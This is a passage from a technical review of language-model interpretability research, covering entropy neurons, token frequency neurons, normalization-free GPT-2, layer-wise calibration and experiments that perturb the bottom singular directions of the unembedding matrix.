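In the four-token example, the entropy neuron raises the loss by 0.35 nats if the next token is "cup", which the model already favoured, and lowers it by 4.3 nats if the next token is "idea". Reducing confidence therefore raises the loss slightly when the model is right, but lowers it a lot when the model is confidently wrong.

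Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern for one of GPT-2 Small's strongest entropy neurons, number 2378 in the last layer. They clipped its activation, resetting it to its mean whenever it rose above the mean. Clipping slightly lowered the loss on tokens the model predicted well and raised it on confident mistakes. In one web text, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron's high activation limited the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA-2 7B behaved the same way.

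They call this hedging. The word fits the effect on the loss, but the experiment does not show that the neuron detects likely mistakes. A neuron that lowered confidence equally in every context would also reduce the loss on wrong predictions and increase it on correct ones. Comparing the neuron's activation on right and wrong predictions with the same confidence would test whether it is selective.

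### Confidence in repeated text

To study when these neurons are active, Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens of web text and appended an exact copy, so that GPT-2 Small could predict the second half by copying the first. In the second half, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

They then clipped each neuron's activation in the second half to its mean from the first half. Clipping neuron 2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had kept the model from becoming even more confident. The entropy was already low, so a 70% reduction may be small in bits. Clipping two of the other neurons slightly raised the entropy. Entropy neurons can therefore either raise or lower entropy, as the geometry of the null space allows.

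Exact copies of 100 tokens are rare in ordinary writing, and in this test, lower confidence could only make predictions worse. Natural repetition is less reliable, since a text that has mentioned "Mr. Smith" may later use "Mr." to introduce someone else. In 1,000 passages of web text that each repeated a sequence of six tokens, clipping neuron 2378 reduced the entropy by up to 20%. Another entropy neuron, 2870, was active mainly on the first few tokens of a repetition, when there is the least evidence that the copy will continue.

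The signal comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Stolfo and colleagues switched off individual heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token, the usual attention sink. Switching off one induction head in layer 5 reduced neuron 2378's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Switching off two others as well brought the activation close to its level in the first half.

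The neuron seems to respond more to repetition itself than to which token comes next. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced the layer-5 head's output with its average over the repeated half, which removes most information about specific tokens, the neuron's activation stayed near 8. But adding the same average in the first half, where nothing repeated, had little effect, so this signal alone isn't enough. The head acts on the neuron mostly indirectly. The largest direct contributions come from the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and an attention head in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues have not traced the complete path.

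### Token frequency neurons

A model can also become less certain by moving its prediction closer to how often each token appears in the training text. In Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, the KL divergence between these frequencies and the model's prediction tends to be smaller when the prediction's entropy is higher. Stolfo and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that move the prediction towards or away from the token frequencies.

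They start from a direction in the space of logits, which has one entry per token:

$$f_t = \log \hat p_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_s \log \hat p_s$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the training text. Adding a multiple of $f$ to the logits makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely. This direction is defined by word counts, so it need not coincide with the token pattern of the first singular direction, which also seems to follow frequency.

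The test resembles the one for entropy neurons. Write $z$ for the original logits and $z'$ for the logits after mean ablation of a neuron. A correction restores the original amount of $f$ and leaves the rest of the ablation in place:

$$\tilde z = z' + \frac{(z - z')^\top f}{\lVert f\rVert^2}\, f$$

If the loss changes much less with $\tilde z$ than with $z'$, the neuron acts mainly through the frequency direction. (The corrected logits may be ones that no hidden state could produce, because $W$ maps hidden states to only a $d$-dimensional set of logits.) Several last-layer neurons in Pythia-410M passed this test, and ablating them changed the distance from the corpus frequencies about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons. Pythia-1B and GPT-2 Small also have such neurons, but in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons change that distance much more.

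Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons can change which token ranks first, because they add a fixed pattern to the logits instead of shrinking them all. Their effect on confidence also depends on the context. Suppose a neuron lowers the logit of "the" by 0.5 relative to "cup". If the model gives "the" 70% and "cup" 30%, "the" falls to 59% and the entropy rises from 0.88 to 0.98 bits. If the model instead gives "the" 30% and "cup" 70%, "cup" rises to 79% and the entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.73 bits.

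When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M becomes more active, the model's prediction moves towards the token frequencies of the corpus and becomes less confident. The neuron's output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect from this effect.

Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. The algebra supports only part of this. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ against $f$ changes the KL divergence from the corpus frequencies to the prediction $p$ by

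$$\varepsilon\Big(\sum_t \hat p_t \log \hat p_t - \sum_t p_t \log \hat p_t\Big)$$

This is negative when the prediction favours more common tokens than the corpus does on average. The prediction only has to favour them in contexts where the neuron is active, not across all text. The published comparison also covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly, which are probably more common than average. A model with no overall bias towards common tokens could therefore show the same result.

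In repeated text, neuron 417 instead raises the model's confidence. Its activation rises in the second half, and clipping it makes the model less confident. This may be because, as the "cup" example suggests, when the model is about to copy a rare word, that word's main competitors are common tokens, and suppressing them makes the copied word more likely.

### Why direct logit attribution misses this route

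Direct logit attribution is a standard way to split a prediction among the parts of a model. It divides what each neuron or attention head adds to the hidden state by the whole state's normalization scale, then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. These contributions add up to the logits, apart from constant terms.

The method holds the scale fixed, although every component helps determine it. It therefore attributes almost no effect to an entropy neuron, as in the last column of the four-token table. Decoding the neuron's output weights into a list of tokens would also mislead, because the list would reflect the small leftover effects on the logits. The logit lens, however, recomputes the scale for each hidden state, so decoding the state before and after the last MLP can reveal a change in entropy, but not which neuron caused it.

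The error also affects ordinary components. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed an attention head's output, recomputed the normalization, and compared the actual change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct logit attribution. In GPT-2 Small, the average error of direct logit attribution was 49% of the average size of the true effect.

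### GPT-2 without normalization

Baroni and colleagues also built models in which the mechanism cannot work. They replaced the standard deviation of the current state with a fixed average in one LayerNorm at a time, fine-tuning the model between replacements. On web text, the resulting GPT-2 models had a loss only 0.01–0.07 nats higher than versions that were fine-tuned for the same amount but kept LayerNorm. The title of the later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, limits the claim to small models.

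In the original GPT-2 Medium, mean-ablating three entropy neurons together lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without normalization, the same ablation changed neither, although the neurons still had output weights with large norms and the unembedding had almost the same null space as in the fine-tuned version with normalization. Removing normalization also made direct logit attribution exact.

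The effect disappears, as expected from the algebra, because fixing the scale leaves an entropy neuron with only its direct effect, and these neurons were selected for having a small one. The experiment confirms that the direct effect is negligible in a working model and that the scale was the important part in GPT-2 Medium. It is weaker evidence about Pythia and Gemma, where the scale explains less of the effect. It is also unsurprising that the neurons remain after fine-tuning, since it lasted only a few hundred steps and weight decay had little time to shrink them.

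Without normalization, GPT-2 Medium became overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats. The loss of the entropy neurons can explain only part of such a change. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the three strongest ones in the fine-tuned model with normalization brought its entropy down to that of the model without it, but a gap of 0.06 nats in the loss remained. In the largest GPT-2, removing normalization lowered the entropy only from 2.40 to 2.38 nats, and fine-tuning alone lowered it slightly further, to 2.36. (Baroni and colleagues call this model an exception because ablating its entropy neurons raised its confidence, but that is also what they found in GPT-2 Medium.)

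Removing normalization also shortened the first token's hidden state in GPT-2 Medium. Its length normally reaches about 3,600, but without normalization it stayed between roughly 300 and 500. A fine-tuning penalty on uneven lengths may explain part of this drop, though Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without the penalty. The share of attention heads that placed at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell only from 55% to 45%, so an attention sink doesn't always need such a long hidden state.

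### Calibration before the last layer

High or low confidence is only a fault if it doesn't match the model's accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it gives its top answer a probability of 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by the probability of the top token and averages the gap between accuracy and that probability:

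$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If all predictions fall into one bin with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 70%, the error is 0.10. GPT-2 Medium is overconfident without normalization, and its error rises from about 0.019 to 0.034 (the paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020).

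In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) used the logit lens to measure calibration error at every layer. They tested models including Phi-2, LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. On the humanities questions, Phi-2 performed close to chance in the early layers. Its accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. The calibration error rose between layers 25 and 28, then fell until layer 31, the last one, while accuracy hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues call this last stage a confidence correction phase and conclude that calibration does not depend on the final layer alone.

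Entropy neurons may still contribute to the correction. Stolfo and colleagues found strong ones in Phi-2's last layer, which is part of this phase. Those neurons can't explain any improvement that appears in earlier layers, so other components must be responsible for it, unless it comes from the lens itself.

The lens can misstate confidence, as it did in BLOOM, and this is a serious concern. In the middle layers, the measured confidence may not even be about the answer. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which applies the same method to fake-news detection with the answers A and B, reports that the top token in those layers is often an ordinary word. The paper treats only the upper layers as informative. Counting only the probabilities of A and B changed the final calibration error by at most about 0.05.

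A tuned lens wouldn't resolve this, because its training moves its confidence towards the final layer's, which could hide a real correction. A better test would be to replace the output of each component in layers 29 to 31 with its average, one at a time, and measure the calibration of the model's actual answers.

In the one intervention they report, Joshi and colleagues found that small changes to the hidden state along a particular direction reduced the calibration error without lowering accuracy. They consider this weak evidence that a calibration subspace extends across layers. The direction could act through the final normalization's scale, as entropy neurons do, or by shifting probability between the answer letters and other tokens. Repeating the intervention with that scale held fixed would distinguish the two.

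## Changing the final hidden state along the smallest singular directions

In GPT-2, entropy neurons change the model's confidence mostly through the normalization's scale. In a preprint last revised in November 2026, Xu held that scale fixed in ten models and moved the final hidden state along the bottom singular directions. This had a large effect on the prediction, which suggests that these directions also influence it in some other way.

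### Changes of equal length

Xu tested seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B and the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Xu ran each model on 1,536 web texts of 128 tokens and changed only the final hidden state at the last token, where no later layer can compensate for the change. Xu used 512 of the texts to compute an average normalized state $\mu$ and the other 1,024 to measure the effects.

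Write $P_b$ for the projection onto band $b$, one of 20 groups of singular directions of equal size. Xu replaces the component of the normalized state $u$ in the band with the average component:

$$\delta u = -P_b\,(u - \mu)$$

Within the band, each text then loses only what distinguished it from other texts. As a control, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces, each with as many directions as the band, and rescaled each random change to the length of the band's change in that text.

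The rescaling matters because, in eight of the ten models, the bottom band's changes originally had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of the random changes. Without rescaling, a larger effect could come just from a larger change, which is the problem with comparing Cancedda's deletions to random ones.

Changes in the bottom band produced a logit distance only 9–29% as large as random changes of equal length did. But their prediction change, averaged over the texts, was several times larger than that of the random changes, for example 3.5 times in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times in Qwen3-1.7B. They changed the most likely token in 25–48% of texts, depending on the model, compared with 10–29% for random changes. They also raised the loss by 0.17 to 1.23 nats. The share of texts in which the model's top token was the actual next token fell by 3 to 20 percentage points, compared with at most 4 points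 for random changes.

Xu repeated the comparison at earlier positions in the text, on program code, and on instruction-tuned versions of two models. The result held in 55 of these 56 combinations, failing only for Qwen3-8B at the eighth token of code.

### The consequence spectrum

To see where in the spectrum the effect arises, Xu divides each band's Fisher term by its logit distance and compares the result with that for random changes:

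$$C_b = \frac{\sum F_b \,/\, \sum D_b}{\sum F_{\text{rand}} \,/\, \sum D_{\text{rand}}}$$

The sums run over the texts. Xu calls the values of $C_b$ across the 20 bands the consequence spectrum. A value of 1 means the band's changes affect the prediction as much per unit of logit distance as random changes do.

Over most of the spectrum, $C_b$ stays within about a factor of two of 1. It rises steeply only in the last few bands and peaks in the bottom band in every model. In one run over all ten models, the bottom band's value ranged from 12 to 38.

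Small singular values can't produce this rise by themselves, because multiplying all of a band's singular values by the same factor changes $F$ and $D$ equally. Large variation in the hidden states doesn't explain it either. Xu built a subspace of the same size from the directions along which the states vary most, and its value was between 0.4 and 2.5.

The top band usually affects the loss at least as much as the bottom band, despite the bottom band's high $C_b$. In nine of the ten models, replacing the top band's component of the state raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats, at least as much as replacing the bottom band's component. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the bottom band's component raised the loss more, by 0.79 nats compared with 0.60 for the top band. The top band's $C_b$ was between 0.4 and 2.4, so it affects the prediction mainly by changing the logits by a large amount.

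For changes of a given length, the Fisher term is above the random level at both ends of the spectrum and lowest in the middle. Ranking directions by singular value therefore places the top band correctly but the bottom band too low.

### Most of the extra loss comes from a few texts

The average hides how little happens in a typical text. For the median text, the bottom band's change raised the loss by at most 0.02 nats more than a random change did, and in some models by less than a random change. The tenth of texts with the largest excess accounted for 63–115% of the total. (A share above 100% is possible because the remaining texts together had a negative excess.)

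In 83–93% of texts, changing the hidden state in the bottom band affected the prediction more per unit of logit distance than random changes did. But it moved the logits much less, so it changed the prediction more in total in only 47–68% of texts. The total change was large in only a minority of texts.

### How the leading candidates differ

Xu's explanation is the one that the algebra allows: the few plausible tokens differ along the bottom band, although the vocabulary as a whole varies little there. To test it, Xu takes the rows $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the two most likely tokens and measures how much of their difference lies in a band:

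$$\mathrm{share}_b = \frac{\lVert P_b\,(w_1 - w_2)\rVert^2}{\lVert w_1 - w_2\rVert^2}$$

In the four-token example from the section on algebra, the rows of "cup" and "glass" differ only along the small direction. That direction therefore accounts for 100% of the difference between them, although its squared singular value is only 2.7% of the sum of all the squared singular values.

If the difference between two rows pointed in a random direction, 5% of it would lie in the bottom band. For two tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, the expected share is about 2%, because the band's singular values are small, but for the two leading candidates it is several times 5%.

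Leading candidates tend to be common tokens, so this could be an effect of frequency. As a control, Xu drew pairs of tokens in proportion to their average predicted probability. The share for these pairs was already 7 to 11 times that for random pairs, and the share for leading candidates was 1.3 to 1.6 times that for the control pairs. Most of the effect comes from differences among generally probable tokens, and the particular context contributes less. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the logits of very frequent tokens depend on both ends of the spectrum.

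Spelling variants aren't the explanation. The two leading tokens differed only in capitalization, a leading space or an inflection in 126 of 10,240 cases.

Across the 20 bands, the leading candidates' share, divided by that of random pairs, follows the consequence spectrum closely. The logarithms of the two correlate at 0.95 to 0.98. This looks like strong confirmation, but the algebra guarantees much of it. For changes in random directions within a band, the definitions of $F$ and $D$ give

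$$C_b \approx \frac{\sum_{s<t} p_s p_t \lVert P_b(w_s - w_t)\rVert^2 \Big/ \sum_{s<t} p_s p_t \lVert w_s - w_t\rVert^2}{\sum_{s<t} \lVert P_b(w_s - w_t)\rVert^2 \Big/ \sum_{s<t} \lVert w_s - w_t\rVert^2}$$

with the probability-weighted sums averaged over the texts. The top line is the band's share in the differences between plausible tokens, and the bottom line is its share in the differences between all tokens. The correlation mainly shows that the two leading candidates represent the other plausible pairs well.

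Comparing texts is more informative. Xu divided the texts into ten groups by the bottom band's share of the difference between the leading candidates. The excess loss was near or below zero in groups with an average share below 5%, and rose only above that level. The share can therefore be used to identify the texts in which the bottom band matters. In the Llama and Qwen models, the relation between share and excess loss held after Xu accounted for the prediction's entropy and the gap between the two leading logits.

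### Where the probability moves

A large share makes a large shift between the leading candidates possible, but it doesn't show that the shift happens. Let $q$ be the combined probability of the two candidates before the change and $q'$ their combined probability after it. The prediction change then splits exactly into three terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q') + q\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{pair}} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rest}}$$

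Here $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q')$ measures the shift in probability between the pair and the rest of the vocabulary. $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{pair}}$ measures the change in how the pair's combined probability is split between the two candidates, and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rest}}$ does the same for the split among all other tokens.

Of the bottom band's excess over random changes, 44–64% came from movement between the pair and the rest, 27–51% from movement within the pair and 1–15% from movement among the rest. Most of the excess therefore involved the leading candidates, but at most about half of it was movement between the two, such as from "cup" to "glass". In eight of the ten models, when the top token changed, the former runner-up replaced it less often than under random changes.

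Movement within the pair still distinguishes the bottom band. It made up a larger fraction of the prediction change than it did under random changes, by 13 to 27 percentage points in the Pythia models, 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and 6 in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-8B the difference was 2 points and its 95% interval included zero, so it does not count as established under Xu's criterion, which requires the interval and the estimates from both halves of the test texts to lie on the predicted side.

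### Temperature and confidence

If the effect depends on a few tokens having most of the probability, it should fade when the prediction becomes flatter. At a softmax temperature of 0.5, changes along the bottom band altered the prediction 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random changes did. At a temperature of 8, they altered it only 0.09 to 0.30 times as much as random changes did.

This decline at very high temperatures follows from the algebra alone. The measurements show that the excess remains at moderate temperatures, including the usual temperature of 1.

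Comparing texts on which the model is naturally more or less confident gives a similar result, without any change to the softmax. In the Pythia models, the excess loss was 0.23 to 2.02 nats for the third of texts with the lowest entropy and 0.01 to 0.33 nats for the third with the highest, so the bottom band matters most where the model is confident. Unlike changing the temperature, replacing the hidden state's component in this band can also change which token is most likely.

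### Replacing the component with one from another text

Replacing the bottom-band component with an average shows that the component matters, but not whether it favours particular tokens. To test this, Xu replaced it with the bottom-band component from another text, the donor, and checked whether the prediction moved towards the donor's prediction.

Suppose "cup" leads "glass" by 1 in log-odds for the recipient text, and "glass" leads "cup" by 3 for the donor text. The difference is 4, so moving the recipient's log-odds a quarter of the way to the donor's produces a tie.

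With randomly chosen donors, the replacement closed no more of the gap than random replacements of the same length. This test was weak because a random donor usually gives both of the recipient's candidates almost no probability. Xu then chose donors whose top token was the recipient's runner-up. In nine models, the median fraction of the gap closed, beyond what random replacements achieved, was between 0.15 and 0.54. The donor's top token became the prediction in 48–66% of texts, compared with 22–40% for random replacements.

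The tenth model was again Qwen3-8B, with a median of 0.13 and an interval from −0.01 to 0.27. So in nearly all models, the component can transfer a preference from one text to another.

The transfer was no larger than expected from the band's share in the difference between the two candidates. The replacement closed 0.17 to 0.74 of the gap when the recipient's top token ranked between 3rd and 100th in the donor's predictions, but only 0.01 to 0.22 when it ranked below 100th. The bottom band thus seems to hold part of an ordinary comparison between plausible tokens, with no sign of a special mechanism for choosing between them.

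### Truncating the unembedding matrix

Engineers can compress a matrix by keeping the directions with the largest singular values and discarding the rest, which gives the smallest possible error in the matrix itself. Xu tested this on the unembedding by removing 5, 10 or 20% of the directions. Xu kept the average component of the removed directions as a constant and did not retrain the models.

Removing the directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing random directions, in every model and at every level. At 20%, the difference was 0.11 to 1.24 nats. In almost every case, this truncation nevertheless moved the logits less than the random one. (The exception was Llama-3.1-8B at 5 and 10%.)

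Xu then ranked the same singular directions by the Fisher term that removing each one should produce on average:

$$\kappa_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big((u-\mu)^\top v_i\big)^2\, \sigma_i^2\, \mathrm{Var}_p(a_i)\right]$$

The formula multiplies three quantities: how far states extend along the direction, how strongly the matrix amplifies it, and how much the plausible tokens differ along it. Ranking directions by singular value uses only the amplification. Removing the 20% of directions with the smallest $\kappa_i$ raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than removing random directions did. At most 27% of these directions were also among those with the smallest singular values.

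Xu takes this as evidence against judging directions by distance, but another result weakens that argument. A third method, adapted from the compression technique SVD-LLM, minimizes the average error in the logits over real hidden states. It counts every token equally, regardless of plausibility, yet it did better than the ranking by $\kappa_i$ in eight of the ten models at 5 and 10%, and in nine at 20%.

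The comparison isn't quite fair because the third method can remove any subspace, while the ranking by $\kappa_i$ can only choose among singular directions. Xu therefore also tried a version of the third method that weights tokens by their probability. It beat the unweighted version in only a minority of the models at 5 and 10% and in four of the ten at 20%. For compression, accounting for how far hidden states extend along each direction seems to matter more than accounting for which tokens are plausible.

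### Two studies that found little damage

Two other studies removed the same part of the spectrum and reported that the model's choices hardly changed. In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) propose a detector for hallucinations, or false statements by a model. They call the bottom 5% of singular directions a reasoning subspace and assume that the unembedding filters it out. To check this, they removed the subspace from the final hidden state in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. They report that tokens generated by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, kept their top rankings.

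Joshi and colleagues deleted the smallest 5, 10 and 15% of the singular values of Phi-2's unembedding matrix. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed little, while calibration error rose in some cases and fell in others.

The studies differ in nearly every part of the design:

| Study | Change | Text | Measure | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | bottom 5% replaced by its average | web text, code | whole prediction, loss, top token | equal length |
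| Hu and colleagues | bottom 5% deleted | questions with short answers | rank of generated tokens | none |
| Joshi and colleagues | bottom 5–15% deleted | multiple-choice questions | accuracy and calibration over the answer letters | none |
| Cancedda | bottom 5% deleted | web text, code | loss | equal number of directions |

Joshi and colleagues consider only the probabilities of the answer letters, so they can't see probability that moves from the letters to other tokens. In Xu's data, the largest part of the effect is probability moving between the two leading candidates and the other tokens. Accuracy can also stay constant while individual answers change, if as many become right as become wrong. The two results are therefore compatible, although Xu did not test Phi-2.

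The conflict with Hu and colleagues is more direct, because both studies include Llama-3.1-8B. Xu repeated their deletion on that model, also without folding or centring the matrix, but used web text. The original top token stayed first in only 47% of texts, compared with 68% after random deletions of equal length, and the prediction changed 4.3 times as much as it did after the random deletions.

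In the Qwen3 models, the comparison with random deletions depends on how one scores the ranking. Deleting the band removes 47% of the state's squared length in Qwen3-1.7B and 69% in Qwen3-8B. The top token stayed first in 15–16% of texts, slightly more often than after random deletions (5–13%). But its median rank fell to 3,434 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37,732 in Qwen3-8B, compared with 57 and 1,110 after random deletions.

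These tests show that the finding of Hu and colleagues does not extend to ordinary web text, but it may still hold for short answers to questions. The answer tokens may lead by so much that they remain the top prediction after a large change. This explanation is uncertain because Xu found the greatest excess loss where predictions were most confident. Repeating the deletion on the original questions, with a random control and a measure of the whole prediction, would show whether the finding holds there.

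The hallucination detector doesn't depend on that claim. It is a small network trained on answers labelled true or false, and its only input is the state's component along the bottom 256 directions. On the TriviaQA questions with the Qwen model, it scored 92.8%, compared with 83.1% for a method based on the model's probabilities (chance is 50%). On another set of questions, it scored 84.0% with the bottom directions and 67.6% with randomly selected singular directions.

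So the bottom band contains information about whether an answer is correct. Hu and colleagues interpret this information as a trace of the model's reasoning. If Xu is right, some of it could be about which candidate answers were close competitors, and that information does reach the logits.

### The null space and the bottom band

Xu's results and the description of the bottom directions as a null space mostly concern different directions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small with singular values close to zero. A band of 5% in that model would contain 38 directions, most of them outside the null space.

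In Xu's ten models, which do not include GPT-2, the mean squared singular value of the bottom band is 0.31 to 0.41 times the average over all directions. A typical step within the band therefore moves the logits roughly 60% as far as a step of the same length in a random direction.

Only the two Qwen models have near-zero singular values in the bottom band, two in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B. The directions with these values make up 43% and 38% of the squared length of the band's change, respectively, but contribute almost nothing to the logits. When Xu left them out, the prediction change rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times that of random changes of the same length in Qwen3-8B, and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in Qwen3-1.7B. The near-zero directions therefore dilute the effect, which comes from directions whose singular values are small but large enough to affect the logits.

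This may also explain why Qwen3-8B is often the exception. The donor test without the near-zero directions gave a median of 0.15 in that model, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.24.

Xu's main experiment also differs in that it holds the normalization's scale fixed, so it measures only the direct effect on the logits. When Xu recomputed the scale in additional tests on other positions, code and instruction-tuned models, the ratio of the bottom band's prediction change to the random level stayed the same or grew by up to 21%.

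Recomputing the scale acts partly like a change in temperature. To test whether this explained the result, Xu removed the part of each logit change that was proportional to the original logits. The bottom band's Fisher term was still above the random level in every model.

Baroni and colleagues found that ablating entropy neurons had no effect in a GPT-2 model without normalization. This result is compatible with a strong direct route, because those neurons write almost entirely along directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Xu instead replaces the state's whole component in a wider band of directions, regardless of which parts of the model produced it.

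The distinction may also explain why Stolfo and colleagues attributed less of the entropy neurons' effect to the scale in Pythia than in GPT-2. Xu found no near-zero singular values in the Pythia models, so these neurons probably also change the logits directly there. This could be tested by holding the scale fixed and measuring how each neuron shifts the log-odds of the leading candidates.

### Limits and replication

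The result holds under most of Xu's changes to the method. It holds in all ten models when the matrix is folded but not centred, as Cancedda's description suggests. Without folding or centring, it fails in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, where the bottom band's prediction change is 0.71 times the random level. Xu also removed the 16 coordinates with the most extreme values from the states. In Qwen3-8B, the bottom band then no longer moved the logits clearly less than random changes did, but its prediction change was still 10.4 times the random level.

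The experiments cover models of up to 8 billion parameters and texts of up to 128 tokens, and the instruction-tuned models received plain text without their usual chat format. Some of the changed states may never occur in a model's normal operation. The donor test reduces this concern because its components come from real texts, but combining components from two texts can still produce an unnatural state.

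There seems to be no independent replication. The closest earlier evidence is Cancedda's finding that, in LLaMA-2, deleting the bottom band of singular directions after the final layers raised the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions. This supports the sign of the effect in an older generation of Llama models, but not its size when the changes have equal length.

Nobody has yet compared equal-length changes to the hidden state at earlier layers. The prediction there depends on how later layers process the state, so the unembedding's singular directions may not be the right ones to compare.
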